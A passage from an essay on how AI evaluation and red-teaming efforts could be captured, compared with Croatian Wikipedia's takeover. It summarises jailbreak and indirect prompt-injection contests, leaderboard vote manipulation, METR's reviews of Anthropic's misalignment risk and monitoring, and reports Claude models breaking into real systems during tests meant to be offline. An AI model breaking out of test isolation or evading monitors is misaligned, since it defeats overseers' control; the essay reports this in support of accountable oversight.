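Narrow scope is much better documented, because developers publish it. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) from its public bounty and asks people to report them by email instead. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems, such as AI agents that take harmful actions. This programme also excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI handles some of them in private campaigns that researchers can apply to join.

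OpenAI has a sensible reason for this exclusion. Many jailbreaks only make a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine, and paying for all of them would bring in more trivial reports than the staff could handle. But the exclusion also means that OpenAI pays outsiders mainly for finding the kinds of fault it has decided to look for. It is unknown whether serious faults go unreported as a result.

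Rewards also influence what people look for. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026. That is about seven times the main prize in the biology bounty and about as much as Gray Swan's 2025 prize pool. Someone who tests models for a living therefore has a good reason to look for security flaws first, though the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show which faults OpenAI considers more important.

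A confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message in OpenAI's biology bounty. Work for its expert network can also stay confidential indefinitely. However, OpenAI told applicants that membership would not stop them from publishing their own research, and that it had published many findings from its earlier red-teaming.

Secrecy is easy to justify for biology, since a published method for defeating the safeguards could help someone make a weapon. The same terms would let a company hide a result that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. None of these documents is evidence that a company has done so. Anthropic's public bounty is somewhere in between. The company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, for which its policy sets no deadline.

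### Dependence on access and prizes

Anyone who studies a closed model needs an account, which the developer can suspend. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

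The suspensions are documented, though mostly in anonymous reports. Their effect on everyone else is harder to establish. Longpre and colleagues thought that some researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble, but the team would not have spoken to people who gave up entirely.

Researchers can reduce this dependence by studying models that anyone can download. They can test these models on their own computers without an account, much as a dissatisfied group can fork an open project. But this doesn't help people who want to test the closed models that most of the public uses.

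Contest participants depend on the organiser for more than prize money. Gray Swan promotes the weekly challenges in its *Proving Ground* as a way to build a record that gets people hired, and the ten best entrants in the 2025 contest could get fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone hoping for such a job may hesitate to criticise the contest in public, but this is a guess, and no one has studied whether it happens.

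Gray Swan, in turn, depends on the companies whose models it tests. It names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform. When it relaunched its contests in October 2026, it offered $300,000 in prizes, with support from AI labs, for breaking models from leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises the findings as something developers can cite in safety reports and submissions to regulators, so a developer can help pay for a test and then present the result to a government.

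Unflattering results have still been published despite these ties. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, including the sponsors' own. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

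Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped to design the scenarios. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also co-wrote the paper. Google is not named in either group, although the list of designers may be incomplete. A developer that helps to write a test can learn in advance what it will contain, though this doesn't show that the design favoured anyone. Developers also know how people use their agents, so they can make the scenarios more realistic.

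The organisers also decided who would see the data. Each participating developer received the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The British and American government institutes received everything, and the American one helped analyse it, according to NIST. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on a single open-weight model, none of which worked on a closed model. Gray Swan will run the full test for others on request. Publishing working attacks on widely used models would be risky, but withholding them means that independent researchers must rely on Gray Swan or a government to check the ranking.

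### Where participants could still gain control

A group of participants would have the best chance of taking control where the organiser lets people outside its staff make decisions. Judging panels are the clearest example. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* run by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, three randomly assigned judges review each submission and two must approve it.

Suppose a contest has 12 judges and 4 of them secretly agree to favour their friends. There are 220 possible panels of three. The number on which the group has a majority is

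(6 × 8) + 4 = 52

because there are 6 ways to choose two of its members and 8 ways to add an outsider, plus 4 panels made up entirely of members. A third of the judges would therefore control about 24 per cent of the panels. If the same three judges heard every case, a group would need only two of them to control everything. Random assignment from a large pool is a cheap defence, though it doesn't help if the group also chooses the pool.

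Contestants could also gain authority over the contests, because the fast-tracked interviews offer them a route to jobs at Gray Swan, which runs the contests, or at the institute that hears appeals. Jia Tan gained authority over xz Utils in much the same way, by doing good work, and skill at breaking models is no better evidence of loyalty than skill at writing code. However, an employer would have to hire the contestant first, and nobody has reported a contestant using this route in bad faith.

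If existing members of a list of vetted experts recommended new ones, a few friends could fill it with people they liked, as Admin 1 did with Croatian Wikipedia's offices, or keep out researchers who disagreed with them. OpenAI has not explained how it compiled its list of trusted biology testers, so whether this risk applies to it is conjecture. OpenAI also accepts applications, which makes it harder for one group to control who gets in.

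Shared chat channels are a smaller risk. Gray Swan announces results on Discord, one of the services the Croatian group used to make decisions in private. A moderator there could remove critics or tell friends about opportunities first, but could not approve a submission or award a prize. The risk would grow if organisers started to assume that a few regulars in the channel spoke for the whole community.

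Volunteer organisers of public red-team events most resemble Wikipedia's administrators. They may choose which faults count, recruit the judges and decide who sits on an appeals panel. A small group may also have few written rules for replacing its members. No takeover of such a group is on record, but a faction that managed one could shape an entire event, and outsiders might accept the results because no company had run it. AI companies could still refuse to supply their models the following year.

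Gaming is more likely than any of these takeovers because contests offer prize money. The 2025 contest gave $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed, so one person could try to claim the prize more than once by using sockpuppets, which won elections on Croatian Wikipedia. Gray Swan banned multiple registrations.

A few strong contestants can also change a ranking without breaking any rule. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. If those people had agreed to leave one company's model alone, that model would have looked safer than it was. The organisers made this harder by hiding the models' names and giving each participant a different set of aliases. Most of the models also faced between 130 and 160 people each.

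### Legal protection for independent testers

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments to people who test released models in good faith. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting faults, such as keeping a fault secret for an agreed time, usually 90 days. It would also waive any terms of service that banned the research. The promise would cover only civil claims, since a company cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

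A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would have to give reasons for a suspension, offer an appeal and restore access to anyone it had wrongly penalised. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits decide who qualified for access, which would leave less room for favouritism. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

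This would move the gatekeeping to universities and non-profits. Each would approve its own network of researchers, and a few well-connected people there could favour their friends. Longpre and colleagues worried more that companies would pick only a few partners and leave out critics. Several independent gatekeepers would help with both problems, because a researcher rejected by one could try another.

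The disagreement with developers is largely about who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to Meta and Anthropic reserving "final and sole discretion" over that decision, since researchers cannot rely on a promise that the company can interpret as it likes. Anthropic still used those words in May 2026, though it added that it would generally presume good faith if researchers followed its guidelines. Companies have some reason to keep this power, because criminals can also claim to be researchers. An independent reviewer could also address that problem, but none of these policies provides one.

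OpenAI responded faster, extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety and to research on model vulnerabilities after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities it covered. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made their case to the US government, noting that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

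In January HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work. According to CyberScoop, the safe harbour builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

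Adoption of HackerOne's AI safe harbour is voluntary, and the announcement named no company that had signed up. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the entry for the safe harbour is blank, which could mean that Anthropic had not adopted it or that nobody had filled in the form. The safe harbour's text addresses the legal half of the 2024 proposal much more fully than the technical half, so researchers who aren't sued can still lose their accounts.

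### Reporting a fault to more than one company

Legal protection doesn't help researchers much if they don't know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that the systems asked for different information and accepted different kinds of problem. Only three allowed anonymous reports, which matter to people who fear losing access. The same fault often affects several models, but there was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, so researchers had to notify each company separately.

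FLARE-AI is a reporting system that accepts faults of every kind, following its team's 2025 work on flaw disclosure. Users fill in one form, with as few as six required answers, and can send the report to several developers, public agencies and incident databases at once. The team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some of the organisations it worked with have agreed to connect their own systems. The team has tried prototypes with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the system leads more people to report faults or companies to fix them sooner.

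FLARE-AI would be a poor target for capture. It does not keep the reports, and reporters can download copies and send them wherever they like, so whoever controlled it could not suppress a finding. Its maintainers still choose the categories of harm and the list of recipients, and Longpre and colleagues accept that others may dispute those choices. Because the code is open, critics could run their own version, but they would have to persuade AI developers to read reports from it.

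## Where AI evaluation differs from editing an encyclopedia

Readers who doubted Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac could compare it with published histories, but people who doubt an AI test result may never see the questions. Editors driven out by the administrators could write elsewhere, while people who leave a testing project may lose access to the models. When a test is fully public, however, an outsider can rerun it and show that a score is wrong, which no critic could do for a disputed paragraph of history. Some of these differences affect how easily a group could take over a project, and others mainly affect how long it could keep control before anyone noticed.

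### Checking a result

If a benchmark's questions, answer key and code are public, an outsider can rerun it on the same model. This lowers the risk of capture, because a faction that tampered with the scoring would leave evidence that people could find without its permission.

A rerun can still be inconclusive. Abbas and colleagues often had to investigate why their scores differed from the published ones, because the tests' creators had not published the exact settings. The company that hosts a model can make a larger difference. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) gave the same 128 office tasks to copies of one model at two hosting companies. One copy scored 26 and the other 62. The researchers later found that the first company rejected requests with more than four images, although the test required up to 13, and that the second cut off very long answers. A captor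 could easily blame a suspicious gap on innocent causes like these.

Chance also limits what a rerun can detect. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly and an outsider reruns n questions chosen at random, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 70 per cent, the margin of error is 9 points with 100 questions and just under 3 points with 1,000. A faction that added 3 points to a favoured model's score would probably go undetected with 100 questions but might be caught with 1,000. Outsiders can check more precisely if the project publishes the model's answer to every question, because they can then compare answers one by one. Abbas and colleagues use this method to compare models because it usually gives a narrower margin, and it should help to detect tampering for the same reason.

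Private test data removes most of this protection. Each project restricts access to its hidden questions differently, and Abbas and colleagues found no standard method for letting outsiders use a hidden test safely. Stenstrom and colleagues, who work for Iterate.ai, published their procedure but kept the tasks private. They acknowledge the risk that readers cannot prove a private benchmark wrong. They also withheld the name of a third hosting company because its terms prohibit benchmarking, so even someone who had the tasks could not repeat that result. Hidden data raises the risk of capture, mostly because a captor can go undetected for longer.

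Subjective safety labels cause a different problem. Rerunning a safety benchmark can confirm that the code produces the same score, but not that the answers it counts as harmful are harmful. One of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get experts to agree about harm in mental health. Expert agreement normally reassures outsiders, but after that much discussion it may partly reflect the views of whoever led the sessions. Other interviewees saw disagreement as a sign that people really do differ about what is safe. If so, pushing for agreement hides important differences.

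Subjective labels therefore raise the risk of capture, because a rerun would not expose a faction that had shaped them.

### Leaving and starting again

Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text, and unhappy editors have done so. In 2002 many of Spanish Wikipedia's volunteers left because they feared it would carry advertising, and used its articles to start Enciclopedia Libre. For a time the copy was larger than the original, but Spanish Wikipedia later grew much larger. Croatian editors who moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition lost most of their readers, but they could keep doing the same work because writing an encyclopedia takes little more than sources and a website.

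The public code of a testing project is just as easy to copy, but a fork would lack much of what makes the project useful. It would not have the secret questions, and replacing them can be a large job. FrontierMath needed more than 60 mathematicians to write its questions. The fork's operators would need accounts with AI developers, who could refuse them. They could not retest closed models that developers had already withdrawn, so they could not recreate part of the historical record. Buyers and journalists would also still know the original project's name.

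These obstacles raise the risk of capture for benchmarks with hidden questions and for reviewers who rely on confidential access. When people can't do the work elsewhere, their threats to leave are less credible, so whoever takes control can safely ignore them.

For fully public tests, the risk is probably lower than on Wikipedia. Critics of Croatian Wikipedia would have had to rebuild an encyclopedia of about 200,000 articles, whereas critics of a benchmark can write one better test. The old benchmark will also become less useful as models improve. Users could in principle drop a discredited test overnight, but Li and colleagues point out that people go on citing benchmarks long after the conditions that made them valid have changed. Benchmarks have no equivalent of the notices that software developers publish when a program is out of date. A captured benchmark could therefore keep its reputation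 for some time after specialists stop trusting it.

### A small profession

A Wikipedia editor with a library card can check a claim about Jasenovac, but far fewer people can judge whether a test of deception in AI models really measures deception. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models.

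A project that depends on scarce expertise is harder to take over with fake accounts. The Croatian group's sockpuppets only had to vote, but a false contributor to a testing project has to produce work that specialists will accept. Jia Tan did this on xz Utils, and AI agents that write competent code have since made it easier. Scarce expertise also means fewer people can object if something goes wrong, whereas Serbian Wikipedia had many defenders.

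The specialists often know one another, and many have moved between AI developers, evaluators, funders and government. Paul Christiano led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and founded the research centre where METR began. In 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had also worked at OpenAI. Cotra came to METR from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research that is now called Coefficient Giving. Such moves are normal in a young field, and someone who has helped to train a model has a better idea of where to look for problems.

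They also make independence harder to judge. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants. The comparison shows how informal the standards for AI evaluators still are, though it is not evidence that friendship changed any of METR's findings.

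On balance, the small size of the profession probably raises the risk of capture. The profession resembles the circles of friends that Freeman described, but some of these friends also work for the companies under review. A shared outlook could spread through such a group without anyone planning a takeover, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from expert agreement.

### Money and ownership

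The Wikimedia Foundation hosts every edition of Wikipedia and pays for them from a common budget, so no sponsor could have bought the Croatian one. AI testing projects, however, are often small enough to depend on one or two funders. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for the development of Inspect Evals, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the work of coordinating its volunteers. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name and, under the new one, given Epoch AI a large grant. Projects that look independent of each other can therefore depend on the same funder.

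A funder can attach conditions to a grant or decline to renew it, and the project may have to change its plans even though nobody has won a vote or broken a rule. OpenAI got access to FrontierMath by contract, and Freenode's volunteers lost their network to the owner of a company. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving has used its position to influence a test. The risk is that projects would have few other funders to turn to if a funder ever did.

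Contributors have a harder time taking over a project when its owner can dismiss people, as on Inspect Evals. A typical testing project is therefore less vulnerable than Wikipedia to a faction of its own members, but more vulnerable to whoever funds it.

### Access on the developer's terms

Reviewers of a company's safety claims need access to evidence as well as money, because the company holds most of the evidence. For example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low.

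METR's review, published on 20 October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or block it. It did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

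The public version of Anthropic's report also left out some examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to make its monitoring look better, since publishing examples of failed monitoring could also help people evade it.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It also listed its expectations of evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they assess. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.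 METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

The public could check less this time, even though the reviewers learned more. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that something was missing.

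How outsiders understand an AI evaluation can depend heavily on what the company leaves out of its public report. Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording was compatible with this but conveyed little of the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

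Outside access can also expose problems that a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained the fourth. METR's involvement therefore helped before its reviewers had read anything. But a reviewer who relies on the company for records would never see a transcript that nobody at the company had found.

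### Whether a reviewer without power can be a check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, since a bank cannot revoke its regulator's authority. But Gyges goes further and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all.

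METR's record counts against the stronger claim. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier report in which Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found several faults, including a summary of a staff survey that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

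Tests like these can make a reviewer less dependent on a developer, because anyone with an ordinary account can run many of them once a model is on sale. Working with several developers also helps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of AI agents inside their companies. A reviewer with four such relationships risks less by offending one of them, unless all four would react in the same way.

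As another check, Cotra suggests publishing the evidence so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own view of its reasoning. Companies would find it harder to get away with choosing "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra accepts that disclosure will never be complete. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. Anthropic's redactions in November left outsiders with much less to judge.

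Dependence on access therefore raises the risk that a developer will influence its reviewers, but it does little to help one faction of reviewers seize control from the others. The danger is closer to Stigler's picture of an industry shaping its own regulation than to what happened on Croatian Wikipedia. METR's willingness to publish criticism is good evidence that Anthropic had not captured it by November 2026, because a captured evaluator would probably lose that willingness first.

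### Who could step in

Croatian editors could at least complain to the stewards and the Wikimedia Foundation, but testing projects have no such common authority. NIST publishes guidance but cannot dismiss a benchmark's maintainers, and the European Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to models and the companies that provide them. Anthropic and other developers have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent evaluators. The pledge concerns developers' conduct, so it does not help a contributor who thinks a benchmark's maintainers have abused their position.

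The lack of a higher authority raises the risk for any testing community that governs itself. Wikipedia had higher authorities, but they left the Croatian group in place for about a decade, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Most testing projects also have an owner who is closer to the work and could act within a day, though this doesn't help if the owner is causing the problem.

A new authority would have trouble knowing what to enforce. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that the field still lacks the shared understanding needed to set standards. An authority could more easily investigate narrow questions of conduct, which was also the subject of the successful case against Kubura. For example, it could check who paid for a test or who saw its answers in advance.

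### Changing a ranking without taking control

Someone who only wants a model to rank higher may not need any authority. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found, in an offline simulation of Arena, that an attacker could promote a favoured model or demote a competitor with roughly a thousand votes if there were no defences. The researchers could also identify, more than 95 per cent of the time, which model had written a reply, so hiding the models' names was weak protection on its own.

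Twenty people could cast a thousand votes by casting 50 each. But the thousand-vote estimate comes from a simulation with the defences switched off, so it doesn't show what an attack on the real site would have required. Arena already blocked automated visitors, limited how quickly anyone could vote and looked for malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on further measures, including logins and tests to distinguish people from software. By their analysis, the defences made an attack substantially more expensive.

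This kind of attack is gaming. The Croatian group also used false votes, but to elect officers who could then protect it from investigation. Arena's votes don't elect anyone, so the company could still delete the false ones and change its rules. The attacker might also have to keep voting, since honest votes would gradually push the ranking back.

Developers have less reason to capture an organization that runs a test when they can easily game the test itself. For example, a company that can improve its Arena ranking by testing many versions of a model has little reason to spend years getting allies into Arena's management. But an ideological group that wants to change what a safety benchmark counts as harmful can't do so by voting for one model over another, so it would still need to influence the people who write the labels.

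## Safeguards and what they cost

Ordinary editors on Croatian Wikipedia had no written procedure for removing an administrator. English Wikipedia could already remove administrators for misconduct, but its editors could not force a new election until 2024.

### Limiting and removing officers

According to Wikipedia's administrator recall page, any editor with 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old can start a petition to recall an administrator. If 25 such editors sign within 30 days, the administrator must win a new election or lose the post. An administrator who gets 60 per cent support stays, and the bureaucrats decide the outcome if support is between 50 and 60 per cent.

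Recall shifts the burden of finding votes from an administrator's opponents to the administrator. Where removal takes a 70 per cent vote, nine supporters can save an administrator whom 20 people oppose. Under recall, the same administrator would need 30 supporters to be sure of staying. With 20 to 29, the bureaucrats would decide, and for a time Croatian Wikipedia's only active bureaucrat was Admin 1. Recall also leaves bureaucrat and checkuser powers untouched, and a faction could do a lot in the first year after an election, when nobody can start a petition.

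Editors do use the procedure. One petition in July 2025 reached the required 25 signatures within three weeks. This is weak evidence about capture, because English Wikipedia is too large to be an easy target. Smaller projects would also need a lower threshold. Croatian Wikipedia had only about 24 very active editors in early 2013, so even all of them together could have fallen short of 25 signatures.

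Fixed terms end an officer's powers automatically, so removal doesn't depend on a critic who is willing to challenge the officer. However, a bloc that won the first election can also win the next. Some Wikipedia editions already make administrators stand for re-election, but there is no good comparison of how often administrators misbehave in those editions and in others.

A less burdensome rule removes inactive officers. English Wikipedia's administrators lose their powers after a year without activity, or if they make fewer than 100 edits in five years, according to Wikipedia's inactive administrators page. This leaves fewer forgotten accounts for someone to steal, but administrators can keep their powers by making one edit every 18 days.

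Published limits on officers give a blocked editor a rule to cite, as Serbian Wikipedia's blocking policy did, but they need to be specific. A rule that lets an administrator block anyone for "disruption" does little to limit that administrator. Ryan McGrady studied more than 20 million entries in English Wikipedia's block log from 2004 to 2024, and The Signpost summarised his research in July 2026. Excluding automatic blocks, blocks tended to become longer over that period and the reasons given for them vaguer, such as "disruption".

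### A known path into office

The Croatian group's opponents could not get the powers they needed to resist it. A known path from contributor to decision-maker would have helped them. The best recent evidence on what obstructs such paths comes from *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026), a study by Wikimedia Foundation researchers. It analysed logs from 284 Wikipedia editions and surveyed, in six languages, 805 administrators and 2,244 editors formally eligible to become administrators.

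Since 2018 the number of active administrators had risen or held steady on 84 per cent of Wikipedia editions. But it had fallen on 14 of the 21 editions with the most administrators, mainly because too few new administrators were joining, while departures had stayed fairly constant.

The written requirements were not the main obstacle for people who became administrators. About 69 per cent of them said the official requirements had not been very difficult to meet, while 52 per cent had found the unofficial ones at least somewhat difficult. Interviewees said that on the English and Indonesian editions, candidates were expected to have an existing administrator as a sponsor, and some voters held it against candidates if they nominated themselves. Publishing the requirements for office therefore achieves little if voters apply a different, unwritten standard.

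English Wikipedia has also tried regular administrator elections, in which discussion of the candidates ends before voting starts. The first was a trial in October 2024, and they are now held every five months, according to Wikipedia's administrator elections page. English Wikipedia gained 12 administrators in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, according to Wikipedia's RfA by month page, and most of the increase came in the months when election results were due. This is promising, but in April 2026 The Signpost reported a new drop in active administrators.

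A patient impostor can also follow a published path to becoming an officer. Jia Tan patiently worked up to the role of maintainer at xz Utils, which had no published path. Publishing one makes a project safer only if it produces enough officers to watch one another.

### Who may vote

An eligibility period, during which new members can't vote, forces an attacker to recruit voters before the dispute begins. The best evidence is the OpenStreetMap Foundation's 30-day rule, which kept GlobalLogic's recruits out of an election. An attacker can get around such a rule by having recruits join earlier, but this takes more work if they must make real contributions during that period.

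Waiting periods don't stop anyone from recruiting people who already qualify. In June 2026 English Wikipedia's editors banned Larry Sanger, widely known as the site's co-founder, after concluding that Sanger had canvassed outside the site. The Signpost reported that Sanger was accused of asking 90,000 followers on X to support a proposed group on intellectual diversity. A minimum account age would have excluded followers who signed up that week, but not those who had been editing for years.

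### Records and disclosure

Public records let outsiders reconstruct what officers did, as GregorB did with Croatian Wikipedia's logs. The records did not stop the group that took over, but without them the volunteers would have had a much weaker case against Kubura. The group kept its decisions out of the records by making them in private chats. A rule that a decision counts only if its reasons are posted publicly would not have prevented the chats, but it would have made the officers give reasons that others could check.

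Such a record can be short. *Code of Conduct Committee report for October 2025* (Shuah, 2026) is a public email covering six months of complaints about conduct among the Linux kernel's developers. It gives each of the three complaints a line or so, which is enough to show that somebody reads complaints but not to judge whether the committee decided them fairly.

Disclosure of funding and employment lets readers discount a result, as they did with OpenAI's FrontierMath scores once they knew OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A sponsor can evade a disclosure rule by paying through an intermediary. The rule also doesn't cover friendships or hopes of a future job.

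### Separate jobs and shared keys

If one person writes a test, runs it and judges the answers, that person can produce a biased score without anyone else's agreement. Wohnig and colleagues warn that benchmark creators could collude with model developers. They propose, among other things, running every model in the same sealed environment and having a network of reviewers check the questions. There is little evidence that separating these jobs works in AI testing. The best example is probably Gray Swan's 2025 contest, where government experts heard appeals against the AI judges' decisions. Separation fails if the people doing the different jobs share an employer or funder, since they may then have the same reason to want a particular result.

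If only one person can publish a release or renew the web address, the project stops when that person falls ill or leaves. Sharing the keys and accounts with a second person reduces that risk but gives an attacker another target. At xz Utils, Lasse Collin and Jia Tan could each publish a version alone, so having two maintainers didn't protect the project against either of them. A project is safer when several people hold keys and every release requires two of them.

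Two-person checks can fail if the two people are friends. Wikimedia requires any edition that has checkusers to have at least two, so that each can watch the other, but the Croatian group got round this by installing two friendly ones. Monitoring by outsiders helps, though it can be slow. According to The Signpost, English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee learned in May 2025 that an employee had used the checkuser tool on a mass scale, and told editors on 31 July. Trusted people can also do harm by accident. In March 2026, The Signpost reported that security testing had released a computer worm on Meta-Wiki.

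### An appeal outside the project

Croatian editors spent years filing requests for comment that nobody could enforce. In 2021, Wikimedia adopted a Universal Code of Conduct, which sets minimum standards of behaviour for all its projects, and in early 2024 the volunteer communities ratified the charter of a committee to enforce it.

The Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee can investigate when a project lacks the capacity to enforce the code, refuses to do so, or consistently makes decisions that conflict with it (*Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee*). This comes close to describing Croatian Wikipedia, where administrators deleted complaints about themselves. The committee can also see deleted pages and the log of who has used the checkuser tool. Planet Wikimedia's *U4C Election* (2026) explains that requests for comment were never designed for investigations or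 private evidence, and that some cases were too complex for stewards to act on immediately.

The committee takes only cases that mainly concern conduct. It could have looked into the blocks and the bullying, but a false article about Jasenovac alone would not have qualified. This limit is probably sensible, since the case against Kubura also succeeded on conduct.

The Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee's main trouble so far has been recruitment. *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee/Election/2024/Results* lists 37 candidates and 1,300 voters, but the voters filled only seven of the 16 seats. On 30 November 2025 half the seats were still empty, including the one for Central and Eastern Europe, the region of the Croatian and Serbian editions. Planet Wikimedia presents the vacancies as a sign that voters are careful about whom they trust. That may well be right, but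 it leaves eight members to read long reports in languages that few of them know. By August 2025 the committee had already begun to recruit up to four non-voting members to help.

A faction could also try to win seats on the committee. A limit of two members from any one home project makes this harder.

Outside bodies can also be opaque. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation's board postponed an election for some of its own seats six days before voting was due, to move background checks from after the vote to before it. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* calls the reasoning sound but notes that the board gave no specifics. The board then announced the final candidates five days before the new date. Two of the six shortlisted candidates were no longer on the list, The Signpost (2025) reported. Appealing to a body like this protects editors from their local administrators but requires them to trust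 the body.

### Watching for trouble from outside

The Foundation also started work on a Knowledge Integrity Risk Observatory, which collects statistics that might reveal a project in difficulty. *A preliminary approach to knowledge integrity risk assessment in Wikipedia projects* (2021) proposed a public dashboard and, as one early indicator, the entropy of edits by country:

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of edits from country i. If every edit comes from one country, S is 0, and if four countries contribute equally, S is 2. A low value is a reason to look more closely, since one national viewpoint may dominate, but it is also expected for a language spoken mostly in one country. The published comparison covered only editions with more than 500,000 articles, so it left out Croatian Wikipedia.

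The team later settled on two other measures. *Definition of knowledge integrity risks*, an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, lists them as the number of edits that software rates as likely to be reverted and the share of those that editors revert. The Foundation's disinformation staff planned to use the dashboard in their detailed investigations.

These measures should work well against vandalism, but a captured project might pass them easily. On Croatian Wikipedia, experienced administrators added the distortions. Their edits tended to stay, and many of the edits removed were their critics', so a high revert rate could look like a healthy defence. Capture would be easier to spot with measures of power, such as how many new administrators a project appoints, how many people issue most of the blocks, and how many blocked editors had recently criticised an administrator.

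### Rerunning the tests

Keeping a test's questions secret prevents outsiders from rerunning it. Epoch AI found a difference worth explaining when it ran GPQA Diamond, which is public.

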